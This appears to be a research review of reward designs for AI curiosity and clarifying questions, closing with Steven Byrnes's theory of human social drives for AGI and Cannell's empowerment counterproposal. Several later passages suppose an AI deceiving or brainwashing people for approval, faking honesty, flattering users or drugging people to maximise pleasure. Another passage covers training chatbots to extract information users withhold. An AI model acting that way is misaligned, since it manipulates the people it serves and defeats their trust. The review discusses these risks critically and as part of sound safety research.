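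Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so a chatbot that asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones would be asking unnecessarily more than half the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. The same training on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters led to far fewer unnecessary requests, with the chatbot asking about 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones. Its answer score was 0.774, compared with 0.726 for SGP, a rival method that uses the same model, although the two evaluations followed different procedures.

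The reward also depends on which models score the questions and play the user. When the chatbot scored its own questions using its current weights instead of the frozen model, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the chatbot asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions. When a small 3-billion-parameter model played the user, the answer score fell to 0.677. That simulated user's reply matched its intended meaning in only one of the eight conversations checked, and a good question gets no reward if the reply is confused. Human users who misunderstand a question would weaken the training in the same way.

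CIGAsk's chatbot learns what one person meant by one question, which is very limited knowledge of people. Its interest in the user is instrumental, and the reward doesn't require the information to come from a human. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar reward for questions to a simulated user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends the idea beyond users with a model that learns both to ask users about their goals and to query a verifier about what to do next, earning an information-gain reward for each. If a database held the missing year, such a reward would give a chatbot no reason to prefer asking the person.

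### Looking beyond the next reply

A question can be useful because it makes later questions possible. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that rewards for immediate gain don't account for this. They took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed some of the information. For example, one simulated user types only "Palo Alto Japanese food", but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and ideally with a private room. The simulated user reveals each of these facts only if the chatbot asks about it, and otherwise replies with something like "you decide for me".

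The reward for a question has two parts:

reward = α × min(number of new facts, cap) + average over possible continuations of (quality of the final answer − λ × number of further questions)

Here α sets the weight on immediate gain, and λ is the penalty for each further question. The cap stops questions that draw out many facts from dominating the training. With a cap of two, a question about the location, occasion, budget and seating would earn no more immediate reward than one about the location and budget. The longer question could still earn more through the second part, because it leaves less to ask. A question that reveals nothing receives the average value of the continuations from that point, minus λ.

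Zhang and colleagues mapped out the conversations beforehand so that they could estimate the second part without running a simulated user throughout training. A stronger model, which could see the hidden facts, proposed several questions at each point, and the simulated user answered them. The chatbot, which could not see the hidden facts, then learned to favour the questions that had received more reward than the alternatives at the same point.

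Before training, seven chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. The table shows how different methods affected one of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B, on the vaguest requests and on complete ones. Coverage measures how well the final answer matches all the user's wishes, and it falls if the answer omits some of them or assumes things the user never wanted.

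| Method | Asks when vague | Asks when complete | Coverage when vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| Full method | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

The prompt made the model ask questions almost indiscriminately, and it became selective only after training. Much of the improvement came from imitating high-scoring conversations, and comparing alternative questions added a little more. When the reward left out the value of later turns, coverage on the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60. When it left out the immediate gain, coverage fell only to 0.66, but the chatbot learned slightly less from each question.

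These results probably exaggerate how much people would welcome the questions. The benchmark scores answers against facts that the experimenters chose to hide, so asking nearly always helps. Two human judges agreed that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question, but they had seen the complete versions, which made the gaps obvious. Someone who types four words about Japanese food may just want a list of restaurants to browse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is unusually cooperative and that its wishes never change, whereas a shopper may discover what they want while talking. The habit of asking also carried over only partly to a different set of ambiguous questions. The trained model asked for clarification on about 16% of them, up from 1%.

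### Learning from what experts went on to ask

A designer can avoid simulated users by training a chatbot on past conversations. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on records of pharmacists questioning patients about their symptoms. At each turn of a conversation, their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses a language model to list the important information that the pharmacist obtained later in the record. The chatbot's next question scores 1 if it precisely targets something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant.

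The chatbot must also decide whether to continue or stop, and the reward depends on getting this right:

reward = (1 if the decision matches the pharmacist's, otherwise 0) × (1 + β × question score) + adjustments for format and length

β sets how much a good question counts. Because of the multiplication, even an excellent question earns nothing from the first term once the pharmacist had all the information needed. This gives the chatbot a reason to stop that a reward for information alone would not provide.

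On 400 test conversations, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41% and its share of correct decisions to stop from 16% to 93%. A model trained to copy the pharmacists' next words targeted only 8% of its questions precisely, perhaps because two experts can ask about the same things in a different order. Wei and colleagues left very general facts off the lists. Pharmacists often ask whether a patient is pregnant, so a chatbot could otherwise have earned rewards by asking everyone that question regardless of their symptoms.

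Wei and colleagues then deployed a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in a service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. For four weeks, they sent some users to the new model and others to the previous one. The new model obtained complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's measures. These figures do not show how much the training helped without the previous model's scores for comparison.

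Conversations with the new model led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as conversations in a parallel service run by humans. Wei and colleagues call the model's performance "superior" to that of human experts in their abstract but "comparable" in their conclusion. The comparison used historical data from the human service, so the customers or products may have differed. Purchases are also a poor measure of how well the chatbot understood patients, since some patients should see a doctor or buy nothing.

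The deployment is still important evidence that a chatbot can learn from records to question real people in a working service, because CIGAsk's chatbot and Zhang and colleagues' chatbot talked only with simulated users. But the deployed chatbot also learns the experts' habits. The pharmacists tended to finish within three to five turns, and if they neglected to ask about allergies, the reward did not encourage the chatbot to ask either. Wei and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for leaving out such safety questions, which would mean that the designer directly chooses what the chatbot should try to find out.

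### When no task decides what matters

A pharmacist asks questions to choose a medicine, but an oral historian or a journalist may not know in advance which facts will matter. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that information gain can't determine which facts are useful. A recruiter might ask whether a candidate would relocate, or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. If both answers to each question are equally likely, each question yields one bit of information, but only the first is of much use. A fixed list of useful facts would solve that problem but would miss surprises, such as a candidate having worked at NASA.

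If the designer specifies neither a task nor a list, what the language model pursues depends on its own preferences. De Lima and Yang measured these preferences in 11 models. They gave each model a piece of information and an objective, asked if the information was worth pursuing, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "Yes". The models agreed only moderately, with most pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.6, and one model's correlations with the others were never above 0.22.

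To see how such differences add up, De Lima and Yang simulated interviews about controversial topics. At each of 100 steps, the model scored seven views the respondent might hold, usually including four on the current topic, and the program pursued the view with the highest score. Whether the respondent confirmed that view was random. Phi-4-mini covered an average of 23 topics, exploring each at length, compared with 45 for Qwen2.5-14B and 33 for random choice. Two interviewers with the same instructions could therefore form very different pictures of the same person only because they ran on different models.

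The models also did not reliably give lower scores to what they had already learned. When the instructions explained that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5-14B's average score for views very similar to ones the respondent had confirmed was 0.26 with access to the earlier answers and 0.82 without it. When the instructions left out that explanation, access to the earlier answers made almost no difference (0.89 with it, 0.90 without). A reward for learning progress would automatically reduce interest in a familiar fact, but these models needed an instruction, and even that did not work on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The simulation contained no questions and no people, so it is better evidence of the models' priorities than of how a conversation would go.

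### Information that people choose to keep back

Rewarding a chatbot for finding out what the user would rather not reveal raises the hardest questions about consent. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, trained a chatbot to recover facts that users know but withhold, for reasons such as privacy or embarrassment. They tested it on simulated legal clients, based on anonymised court records, who were reluctant to mention facts that could count against them. By the end of the conversations, the trained chatbot had recovered more accurate information than chatbots with fixed instructions.

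There can be good reasons to want this. A defence lawyer who doesn't know the worst facts of a case may give dangerous advice, and a doctor needs to know about drug use that a patient finds shameful. But lawyers and doctors have duties of confidentiality, and the people they question usually understand why. The reward depends on neither condition, so the same training could serve an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim.

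Even a chatbot limited to useful questions can intrude on users' privacy, because users are entitled to withhold facts that would help with a task. Zhang and colleagues warn that training chatbots to ask questions could lead them to seek unnecessary personal information. They recommend restricting what a chatbot may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects and giving users a clear way to decline. Wang and colleagues, who have not deployed their system with real clients, call for informed consent, transparency and professional oversight in any real use.

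These safeguards leave the reward itself unchanged. A designer could go further and treat "I'd rather not say" as a complete answer. The chatbot would then earn nothing more for learning that fact and would lose reward for asking about it again. Without the fact, it would sometimes give worse advice, but it could explain this to the user, who could then decide whether to say more.

### Telling models to be socially curious

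Telling a model to be curious is much easier than designing a reward for curiosity. In *CURIOUSTOGETHER* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a language model discussed a task over two rounds. In some discussions, one or all of the copies had instructions to be curious and ask the others questions. The experiment covered six models and eight tasks, two of which were meant to involve social curiosity.

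In one of the social tasks, the copies play characters who divide up jobs. For example, Lisa, Anna, Michael and Robert have to prepare a legal case, and the jobs include planning the strategy and scheduling meetings. An outcome counts as stereotyped if the men get all the stereotypically male jobs and the women all the stereotypically female ones. The average rate of stereotyped outcomes was about 39.5% without curiosity and 24.6% with it. On the other social task, judging whether actions and excuses are morally acceptable, curiosity made almost no difference.

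The curious models had received other instructions besides the request to ask questions, so Borah and colleagues ran a stricter control with two of the models. Both versions of each model were told to be fair, consider the evidence and revise their views, but only one also had to ask a question. Having to ask a question raised the share of unstereotyped answers by only 1.1 percentage points for DeepSeek (60.9% versus 59.8%) and by 6.0 points for Mistral (59.3% versus 53.3%). The control used only 60 examples per model, but it suggests that much of the original fall in stereotyping may have come from telling the models to be fair and open to changing their minds.

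Neither task measures how much the models learned about one another. A group can avoid stereotypes by ignoring the characters' names, without learning what Lisa is good at or would like to do. The moral judgements have fixed right answers that don't depend on the other participants. A better test would give each copy a private skill or preference, let the group talk, and then ask the copies to predict one another's. If the curious copies predicted better than copies that had asked an equal number of routine questions, the instruction would have helped them learn about others.

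## A proposal to give AI human-like social drives

A model could predict exactly which jobs Lisa enjoys and still have no motivation to let her have them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, looks for a source of such motivation in the innate drives that make humans care about one another. He expects that someone will eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, and that it will learn in much the same way as the brain. Its programmers would have to choose its reward function, the part of the program that determines what earns a reward. Byrnes expects the AGI to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless it has something like human social drives. Nobody has built such an AI, so his research programme consists of a theory of the human brain and some tentative notes on copying parts of it.

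### Fixed rewards and learned concepts

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections, learns from experience and holds the person's world model. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify in detail, and it supplies innate rewards. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the animal for getting food, and reducing its fertility and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects social drives to have similar circuits and points to rodent studies in which small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus trigger social behaviour.

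In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes explains that this division is a compromise between two schools of thought. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution has given the brain separate modules for language, physics, social relations and so on. Many machine-learning researchers think the brain learns all of these with one general method. Byrnes agrees with the machine-learning researchers about the cortex and with Pinker's school about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He regards the division as settled, but a psychologist who thinks the cortex has inborn knowledge of people would see much less need for the rest of his theory.

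If the cortex starts out blank, social drives face what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022), he imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of Rita and her remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex. The genes cannot wire that pattern to a circuit for hurt feelings, because which neurons come to represent Rita depends on his experience. To learn the connection, the brain needs a circuit that produces a signal distinguishing insults from other remarks.

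A programmer who wanted an AI to enjoy people's happiness would have the same problem. The programmer writes the reward function before training, but the AI develops its concept of a happy person during training, and that concept is stored somewhere among millions of unlabelled numbers. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the agent the positions of the other spheres, and CURIO's designers avoided it by listing the user types in advance.

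### From crude detectors to another person's feelings

Imprinting in goslings illustrates how a fixed circuit might connect to something learned. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that each response trains a predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training stops after the critical period. The predictor can then recognise one particular goose, and a reward circuit can use its output because the genes fix where that output goes. The detector can't be very selective, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in applying his theory and says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

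For humans, he begins with crude detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and touch. Newborns' attraction to face-like patterns is a bias of this kind. He proposes that these detectors all turn on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

A predictor then learns to turn on the flag even when nobody is in sight. Its input is the current activity in the cortex, and it adjusts whenever its output differs from the detectors' output. Once it has learned to respond to the idea of a friend as well as the sight of her, hearing her name can turn on the flag. Similarly, people feel nervous when they hear that there is a spider behind them.

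The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If a spider runs past someone who is daydreaming about a concert, that person should learn to fear spiders, not concerts. Byrnes suggests that the spider detector forces the person's attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what is in view.

Byrnes conjectures that in the final step, when the flag turns on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. For a fraction of a second, the parts of the cortex that represent feelings no longer have to match the body's actual state, so they settle on whatever feelings fit the person in view. For example, if a calm woman sees that her colleague Zoe looks tense, the woman's representation of stress becomes active, and a predictor that learned about stress from her own body signals stress to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag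 is on, the circuit can treat that signal as information about Zoe.

This works only if the predictor does not learn from such moments. Otherwise, because the woman's own body is calm, training would treat the signal as an error and gradually remove it. Byrnes therefore supposes that this predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body. A different predictor learns from what she sees. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, this second predictor signals stress whenever Zoe approaches, even if Zoe is relaxed.

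Byrnes calls the process a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, and it need not lead to kindness. It conveys only feelings, because the Steering Subsystem has signals for things like pain and arousal but none for objects such as saxophones. In this theory, social drives therefore can't respond directly to what someone else is seeing or thinking.

To turn the estimate of Zoe's feelings into a reward, Byrnes adds two quantities. One runs from enemy to friend. The other is physiological arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. He draws a circuit rather than writing an equation, but in simplified form it amounts to:

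reward ≈ arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendship is negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative for someone suffering, so a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's pain feels good. If a neighbour and a boss are equally friendly, the boss's displeasure hurts more because the stakes are higher.

The evidence becomes weaker as the theory goes on.

| Part of the theory | Evidence | Byrnes's confidence |
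|---|---|---|
| Crude detectors for one's own species | Newborns' preferences, and innate behaviour towards their own kind in nearly all animals | Very high |
| Predictors that extend the detectors | People react to things they only hear or think about; the location in the brain is a guess | Very high |
| Attention that controls what predictors learn | Animals do turn towards sudden events; the control of learning is conjecture | Fairly high |
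| Brief simulation of another's feelings | Mainly introspection and the lack of an obvious alternative | Fairly high |
| A circuit for compassion and spite | Nobody has located the neurons | Speculative |

Experiments with rats are consistent with the compassion circuit but can be explained without it. Rats choose a path in a maze that helps another rat, and they free trapped rats, but only ones they are friendly with. Byrnes points out that a built-in pleasure in hearing another rat's happy squeak would explain this just as well. To test the flag more directly, he suggests finding the brain's face detector and tracing where its signals go. At least one of those areas should contain cells that respond to voices and touch as well as faces.

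### Sympathy and approval

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the learner.

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward is pleasure when friends or admired people seem happy and displeasure when they seem to be suffering. A man might feel it when he hears that a friend's operation went well, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward is pleasure when such people feel good about the learner and displeasure when they feel bad about the learner. The same man might feel it when the friend thanks him for visiting.

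The same circuit can produce both drives, depending on when it is active. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. If the circuit fires mostly at such moments, the learner comes to want other people to be pleased with him. If it fires mostly when he notices people who are not thinking about him, he comes to want them to be happy. People who are hard to arouse may respond only to strong triggers such as eye contact, so Byrnes predicts, but has not checked, that they will care more about status relative to compassion.

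Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant and its relief pleasant, but people can also avoid the discomfort by not noticing the suffering, most easily by looking away. They may also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person, or really doing fine. Byrnes uses this to explain dehumanisation, such as indifference to the suffering of slaves. A drive to care about people can therefore motivate a learner to avoid finding out about them.

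He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. His explanations include anxiety, love, the desire to look compassionate, and a separate innate drive to think about and interact with other people. That last drive would direct attention to people whether or not they were suffering.

People can also feel sympathy for things that do not need it, such as teddy bears. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. People who care about others can also be manipulated by anyone who can fake distress.

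Approval Reward helps to explain why people follow norms even when nobody is watching. They imagine what their friends would think, and then feel proud or ashamed. But it also leads people to seek status by claiming credit, hiding mistakes and flattering the powerful. The circuit responds to what a person thinks others feel, which may be wrong. Byrnes describes a boy who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, watches anyway, and repeats that he doesn't care. The boy still beams with joy, because he assumes that everyone shares his excitement.

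A reader on LessWrong, a forum where Byrnes publishes, objected that approval might explain why people follow norms but not how they started to enforce them. Punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so if nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for doing so.

Byrnes replied that punishment could begin for other reasons. In his example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy because Beth is making her evening worse. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. Carol can then impress Doris, who values honesty, by getting angry with a liar, because Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. The reader found this plausible, but it depends on how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy, which Byrnes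 has not worked out in detail.

Another reader complained that Approval Reward could explain almost anything, including saving up for a car. This worry is reasonable, because a person might behave honestly to feel approved of, to build a useful reputation, or because asking what the community would think is a good rule of thumb. The theory needs more predictions like the one about arousal to distinguish these motives.

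### Putting the drives into a machine

Byrnes would prefer to leave spite out of an AI's human-like drives, perhaps by permanently setting the enemy-to-friend quantity to "friend". But in his theory a learner uses its own feelings to recognise other people's, so a machine that lacked a major human emotion might fail to recognise it in people. Ordinary image and speech classifiers could serve as the crude detectors. Finding the AI's concepts of human emotions would be harder, and for this he leans towards interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network's internal activity represents.

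Byrnes expects that a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would maximise pleasant feelings regardless of people's wishes, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes that Approval Reward would restrain it. In humans, wanting approval leads people to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

It is unclear whether that pride would survive a great imbalance of power. A dishonest human usually risks getting caught, but a far more capable AI might not. It might also find it easier to brainwash people into admiring it than to earn their admiration. One commenter asked whether an AGI with Approval Reward would modify itself or fool people to get more approval. Byrnes replied that he has strong concerns of this kind but no proof that the approach must fail.

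He is hopeful because people don't always seek approval by changing what others think. Some try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't flatter or brainwash. Someone who takes pride in honesty may also tell a friend an unwelcome truth, knowing that the friend will think less of them. An AI with the same pride would have a reason not to flatter its users.

But Byrnes doubts that rewarding an AI with people's approval would reliably produce this pride. People approve of an AI that seems honest, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start with something close to curiosity. A learner that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding will tend to admire others who seek the truth. Approval Reward could then lead it to take pride in being like them.

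The AI he proposes would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail. His main evidence that curiosity leads to honesty is his own temperament, and he is still unsure how that happens.

### Knowing people and caring about them

A reward for learning progress does not depend on whether anybody benefits, including the person being studied. Suppose a machine can already predict how a man reacts to praise but not how he reacts to humiliation. If praising him would reduce its prediction error by 0.01 and humiliating him would reduce it by 0.20, the machine would receive twenty times as much reward for humiliating him.

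Even knowledge that a machine gains harmlessly can help it do harm. A swindler courting a lonely widow can defraud her more easily if he knows accurately what she longs for, whom she trusts and what would make her suspicious. In Byrnes's circuit, too, the same estimate of Zoe's pain produces compassion if she is a friend and pleasure if she is an enemy. He observes that some sociopaths understand honour very well but don't find it motivating. CURIO's controlling teacher did stop misrepresenting students when its reward depended on their true type, but that reward was for identifying the type and didn't depend on whether the student benefited.

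The best reply is that one has to know people to care for them well. Byrnes notes that sympathetic people who pay little attention to others may want for others what they would like themselves. A sociable man who throws a surprise party for a shy friend may mean well and still make the friend miserable. A powerful AI with strong sympathy and a poor understanding of people could make similar mistakes on a much larger scale. Curiosity about people may therefore be necessary for good care but not sufficient.

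Good care requires knowledge, so a machine that cared about people would have an instrumental reason to seek it. For example, an AI exercise adviser that wanted its user to stay healthy would ask about old injuries. But if its concern worked like Sympathy Reward, it would also have a reason to avoid discovering that its advice had hurt someone. A separate reward for learning how people are doing, whether the news is good or bad, would counteract that incentive. This reward would help most at the beginning. A long illness soon stops providing new information, so a machine motivated only by curiosity would lose interest while the patient still needed help.

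### How many drives a learner needs

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, argues that most human motives come from empowerment and don't need special drives of their own. Empowerment is the intrinsic reward that Jaques and colleagues connected to influence. An agent's empowerment is high if different actions would reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference. Money, health and knowledge tend to increase it. Curiosity does too, because an agent has to predict the world before it can control it.

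People matter in this account because they control so much of a child's world. In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell argues that one general drive leads an infant to learn to control its limbs and later to try to influence its parents' beliefs, which also determine what happens to it. Social status is a form of influence, so children learn to seek it without an innate drive for status. Much of their interest in people is therefore instrumental.

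Byrnes thinks curiosity needs more direction, because a curious machine could spend all its time studying pebbles, or running a simple mathematical rule that generates endlessly complex patterns. He would therefore add a drive to pay attention to humans, including their speech. Cannell replies that infants hear speech all the time, so a general learner will learn it anyway, and inborn detectors only speed this up. He also thinks an agent driven by empowerment would not get stuck on endless patterns, because studying them gives it no control over the world. Kim and colleagues' agent found lifelike movement without a special detector, which favours Cannell's view, but nothing else in its room offered as much to learn.

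Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about status. Byrnes argues that infants cannot calculate which actions will empower them, and that adults often want admiration that is of no use to them. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his goals. Cannell answers that people learn the value of status unconsciously, so their cravings need not match a conscious calculation. Differences in personality could come from genes that affect how strongly a child seeks information or control.

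Everyday observations do not settle whether the desire for admiration is innate or learned. Byrnes says that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared whether a four-year-old who idolised him admired him. An innate drive that responds to important people would explain this, but so would a learned preference for influencing people with power.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than it first appears. Cannell accepts that humans have innate circuits for anger, sexual attraction and altruism, and he describes curiosity and empowerment as completely unsafe by themselves. Byrnes expects about 30 innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. They also favour similar solutions to the symbol grounding problem, in which crude innate circuits help the brain find the matching learned concepts because both are active at the same time.

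Cannell proposes making an AI care by rewarding it for increasing other people's empowerment instead of its own. He argues that the AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because nearly everyone benefits from having more options. He cites an early experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which a simulated assistant opened a door for another agent and moved out of its way without knowing that agent's goal. But when the assistant could plan only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered fewer options.

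Byrnes objects that people want options so that they can use them, for example to enjoy friendship or beauty. An AI that cared only about options might prefer people who kept accumulating them and never used them. It might replace friendship with a more efficient system of contracts and remove people's desire for friends. Cannell would address this by adding a learned model of what people want in the short term, which would require the AI to get to know them.
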